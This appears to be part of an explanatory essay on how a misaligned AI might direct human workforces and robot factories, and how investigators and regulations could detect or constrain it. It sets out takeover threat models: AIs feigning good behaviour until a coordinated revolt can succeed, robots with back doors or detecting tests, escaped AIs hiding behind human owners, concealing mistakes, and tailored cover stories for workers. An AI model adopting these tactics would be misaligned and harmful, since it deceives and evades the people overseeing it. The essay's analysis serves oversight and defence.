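Satellites also can't show who controls a robot factory. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 buildings make robots and a misaligned AI secretly directs one of them. Even a perfect test for robot factories would leave 199 false alarms, and a sharper satellite couldn't remove any of them, because all 200 factories would look alike from above. To narrow the list further, investigators would need to know where each company's money came from, what its robots' software did, and whether anyone who worked there had ever met the person in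 charge.

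## Would an AI need to hide its workforce at all?

Satellites can't show who gives the orders in a robot factory, but in some forecasts this isn't a secret. The company that owns the factory uses an AI to design and run it, tells its investors so, and pays thousands of people to follow the AI's instructions. The workforce is legal, visible and welcome, so a misaligned AI would only have to hide its goals.

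### Building in the open

The researcher Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, described the path to catastrophe he considers most likely in a workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). Before anything goes wrong, AIs already design and run warehouses, factories and data centers, operate robots, write most code and run most investment firms. People understand fewer and fewer of the details, so they judge the AIs by results and leave most of the monitoring to other AIs.

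Christiano doesn't think one misbehaving AI would usually be a problem in this world, because other AIs would oppose it or alert people. He worries that many AIs with the same flaw could turn on people together. As long as a takeover would fail, each AI does best by behaving well. Once it expects enough of the others to join in, joining becomes the better choice, much as people join a revolt when it looks likely to win. A war could trigger this by making it harder for humans to notice problems and respond. He calls these conclusions speculative and puts their likelihood in the "tens of percent".

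In Christiano's scenario, no one needs a cover story for the workers, because the workers, their employers, the banks and the government are all unwitting.

Owners would have a strong commercial reason to put an AI in charge. In a Forethought essay on industrial expansion that they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labor could raise physical output about tenfold. They guess that workers would become twice as productive and organizations three times as productive, and that twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs.

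In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks what would happen once AI could do all human cognitive work. He starts from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaces the human labor with robots and chips, and calculates the fastest rate at which the economy could grow by reinvesting its output. At that rate, physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades today.

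The boom would need human workers at first, because the robots don't exist yet. Binder expects investors to compete for construction workers, and he thinks more humans might work in factories while the boom lasts. He argues that even if machines never learned one task in twenty, people freed from the other nineteen could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That would answer Lee's point that automation leaves the last few percent of a job to humans only if the freed workers could learn those tasks, which Lee doubts for specialized work like chipmaking.

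AI 2027 describes a fictional scenario in which, by mid-2028, large numbers of people who have lost their jobs to AI are moving to special economic zones with few regulations. They work there under a misaligned AI for very high salaries and company shares. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million new robots a month.

MERICS's *Embodied AI* describes Chinese national policies and funds that already promote robotics openly. But the AI bosses in San Francisco and Stockholm ran only a gift shop and a café, and nobody has yet put an AI in charge of thousands of factory workers. Binder's calculation assumes an AI that doesn't exist, and it shows how fast industry could grow but doesn't address whether the AI running it would be misaligned.

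### What openness gives away

An AI that builds openly gives many people a chance to stop it. The owner can shut the site down, engineers can test the robots, auditors can ask where the money went, and a rival company can buy a robot and take it apart. People also object sooner when they know about a project. Google's employees objected to Dragonfly within weeks of learning about it.

Small failures would provide warnings too. Christiano thinks people would probably see AIs do some strange things first, such as disabling a server to hide a mistake. But he is unsure whether AIs that developers trained not to do it again would learn to behave well or only to avoid the kinds of bad behavior that people catch.

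Inspection also works only if the inspectors understand what they see. Suppose an automated factory and its AI auditor jointly fake a profit. The owners find out and hire a second auditor to check the first. After the next fraud they add cameras, then more cameras to watch those. Each fix solves the previous problem, but eventually machines have built most of the cameras and other AIs interpret the pictures. An engineer could walk into the factory and take a robot apart, but would still have to ask an AI what one of the parts was for.

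In Christiano's account, the AIs behave well until a takeover becomes possible. A factory might therefore contain no trace of a plan for years, so even an inspector who understood everything in it might not find one.

People also might not act on a warning. Mark Klein's report about the NSA changed little. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, a whistleblower gives the New York Times a memo suggesting that the leading AI is misaligned. Congress issues subpoenas and the public is furious. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. Binder also expects competition to weaken regulation. He argues that if one American state kept the robots out, the factories and their profits would go to a neighboring state.

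Openness therefore helps most in the early years, while people still understand the factories and can afford to close one.

### When an AI would have to hide

An AI that its developer trusts has little reason to run a secret project. The misaligned AI in AI 2027 doesn't try to escape from its data center, because it keeps getting more responsibility by appearing loyal, including the job of designing its own successor. The headquarters Karnofsky describes makes more sense for an AI that has lost its developer's trust or never had it.

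A misaligned AI might have escaped, meaning it runs on computers its developer doesn't control. It couldn't announce that it was hiring, because the developer and the police would presumably be looking for it. It could still build an ordinary, registered factory through a human owner, so it would have to hide that it was in charge, but not the factory itself.

An AI would need more secrecy if the law prohibited the building work itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. It presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, both countries would move their AI chips to data centers that the other could audit. They would also restrict AI-driven industry to special economic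 zones that all parties would monitor heavily.

These zones would make investigators' work much easier. At present, a robot factory run by an AI is a legal business that looks like any other. Under the agreement, such a factory would be illegal outside a zone, whoever owned it, so investigators wouldn't have to prove anything about the AI's goals.

The scenario's forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes an estimate that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of winning, but objects that China might run one anyway, because joining the agreement would slow America down even if the secret project failed. An escaped AI might also accept odds that a government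 would reject, if it expected people to delete it otherwise.

Such an agreement may never exist. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China's leaders could fully understand the risks of AI and still refuse inspections that exposed sensitive research and weakened the Communist Party's control.

| Situation | Site | Purpose | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
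| Owners and governments pay a trusted AI to build | Open | Open, except for the AI's own goals | Open |
| A trusted AI adds back doors to the robots it designs | Open | Partly hidden | Open |
| An escaped AI builds through a human owner | Can be open | Partly hidden | Hidden |
| The law forbids the building | Hidden, or disguised as something legal | Hidden | Hidden if the AI is acting alone |

A project could also move between rows. A trusted AI might build openly for years and need secrecy only after a new law or a failed test, when it already had thousands of workers. An escaped AI might stay hidden only until AI managers were so common that one more attracted no attention.

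### An AI compared with a government

Most of the organizations that kept the largest secrets in this history were governments or had government backing. Groves could take land, draft people who talked and ask editors to drop a story, and Iraq could punish a worker who spoke to a foreigner far more harshly. An AI has no such powers unless it already controls a government. The evidence for this difference is good, because the records show governments using these powers to protect their projects.

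There is also good evidence that the people who understand a secret are the most dangerous to it. Secret projects lost more information through spies at Los Alamos, an Iraqi engineer and a Syrian official's computer than through any construction worker. An AI might need no human inner circle, since it could do the planning, design and management itself. This is conjecture, because nobody has seen an AI run a project of thousands of people, and the AI Luna lost its own staff schedule.

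An AI would also have to rely on other AIs, most likely copies of itself, to do all this work. Copies might keep a secret better than people because they share goals. But if one copy could be caught or persuaded to confess, perhaps the others could be too. There is no historical record of AI conspiracies that we could use to estimate how often that would happen.

An AI could instruct each worker separately, giving each a different story and answering questions at any hour. The Army had to give thousands of calutron operators much the same story. Tailored stories might keep workers ignorant for longer, but that is conjecture, and they could backfire if workers compared them and found that they didn't match.

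Telling each person a separate story could also increase the risk of exposure. When everyone on a project hears the same story, the risk falls mostly on the few projects with a bad one. If each person's story succeeded or failed independently, nearly every project would include a few people with bad stories. Separate stories would help only if they were good enough to lower the average risk.

A foreman at Oak Ridge could give an order aloud and leave no record, but an AI would have to send its orders through phones, earpieces or screens. Forethought imagines workers also carrying cameras and microphones. If 5,000 workers each received an instruction every five minutes of an eight-hour shift, the AI would send 480,000 instructions a day, and many might leave copies on workers' phones or phone companies' computers.

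Written records, such as Dylan Earl's messages to his Russian contact and the files that inspectors found in Baghdad, have often helped investigators. They are less certain to expose an AI, because most of its instructions would be about bolts and cables, and someone would need a reason to collect them. But the collected instructions could show that every order in the factory came from the same place, just as thousands of soldiers' runs together showed the outline of a base.

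### Rules about who is in charge

Developers who monitor their own systems might catch a misaligned AI before it directed any site. Governments could also add rules for the sites themselves. Three kinds of rules would address what a site is for and who controls it more directly than a permit does.

The first is to require a named human who answers for each AI-directed site and can shut it down. Andon Labs plays roughly this role for Luna. Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson describes the company's businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", but humans had the final say on firing the employee who kept arriving late. According to The Next Web, Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. People who could have overruled Luna let it decide slowly, though the experiment was meant to show what it would do. Someone responsible for a profitable factory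 might be just as reluctant to interfere.

Such a rule could add a question about whether the person in charge takes instructions from an AI, which bank and tax forms now leave out. An owner who thought the arrangement was harmless would probably say yes, and the authorities would then know which business to investigate. An owner who falsely said no could be prosecuted for the false statement, even if nobody could prove what the AI's goals were.

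The question would need careful wording. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a survey in which 42% of EU employers used AI for staffing decisions. If all of them had to answer yes, the register would fill with ordinary offices and shops. A narrower rule might cover only sites where an AI assigns most of the work, or factories that make robots.

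Independent inspections of robots would help find the back doors Karnofsky describes. But a robot might detect a test and behave well until it ended, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Inspectors would therefore need to watch robots at ordinary work as well as in a laboratory, and check later that nobody had replaced the approved software. There might also be no back door, because an AI that already runs the robots through their normal connection doesn't need one. In that case, the useful test is whether people can cut that connection and keep the robots stopped.

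Existing product rules mostly have other aims. New EU rules on machinery, due to apply from January 2027, require an outside body to assess certain machines whose safety functions rely on self-learning software. That should help prevent accidents, but a robot that is safe around its coworkers can still take orders from a misaligned AI. According to another comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a cheat can steer any audit that examines only what the cheat chooses to report.

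Laws on telling workers about AI managers are more advanced. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers about 43 million people who find jobs through apps. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists their rights to be informed about the automated systems that manage them, to get human review of significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Platforms must also declare work in the country where people do it, which could make a foreign client easier to trace.

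EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. The day before, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) later reported that four countries had met the deadline, and that unions feared some of the others would use the occasion to weaken existing protections.

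Critics doubt that legal rights alone will reveal enough about platforms' decisions. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, asks whether workers and regulators will see harmful decisions clearly enough to challenge them. A freelancer who gradually stops receiving invitations may never learn that a ranking system was the cause. Someone who received only polite, well-paid assignments from a misaligned AI would have even less reason to ask for an explanation.

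The directive also wouldn't cover most factory workers, who have ordinary jobs. Aloisi and De Stefano note that no EU law covers every tool employers use to manage such staff automatically. They want the planned Quality Jobs Act to guarantee independent human review and to keep employers responsible for software they buy from others. They also say that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, so unions should be able to bargain over its design. In late November, the responsible European commissioner hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal in early December.

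American rules vary by state. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and firing. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill that would also have required human review of some firings. He objected that its notice rules would apply even to harmless tools.

A rule requiring employers to tell workers when an AI directs them wouldn't reveal the AI's goals. Most workers who were told would probably keep working, and a misaligned AI could break the rule. But if it did, a worker who had never met anyone in charge and suspected that the voice in her earpiece wasn't human would have a specific violation to report. An inspector could investigate without having to believe that an AI was planning to take over the world.
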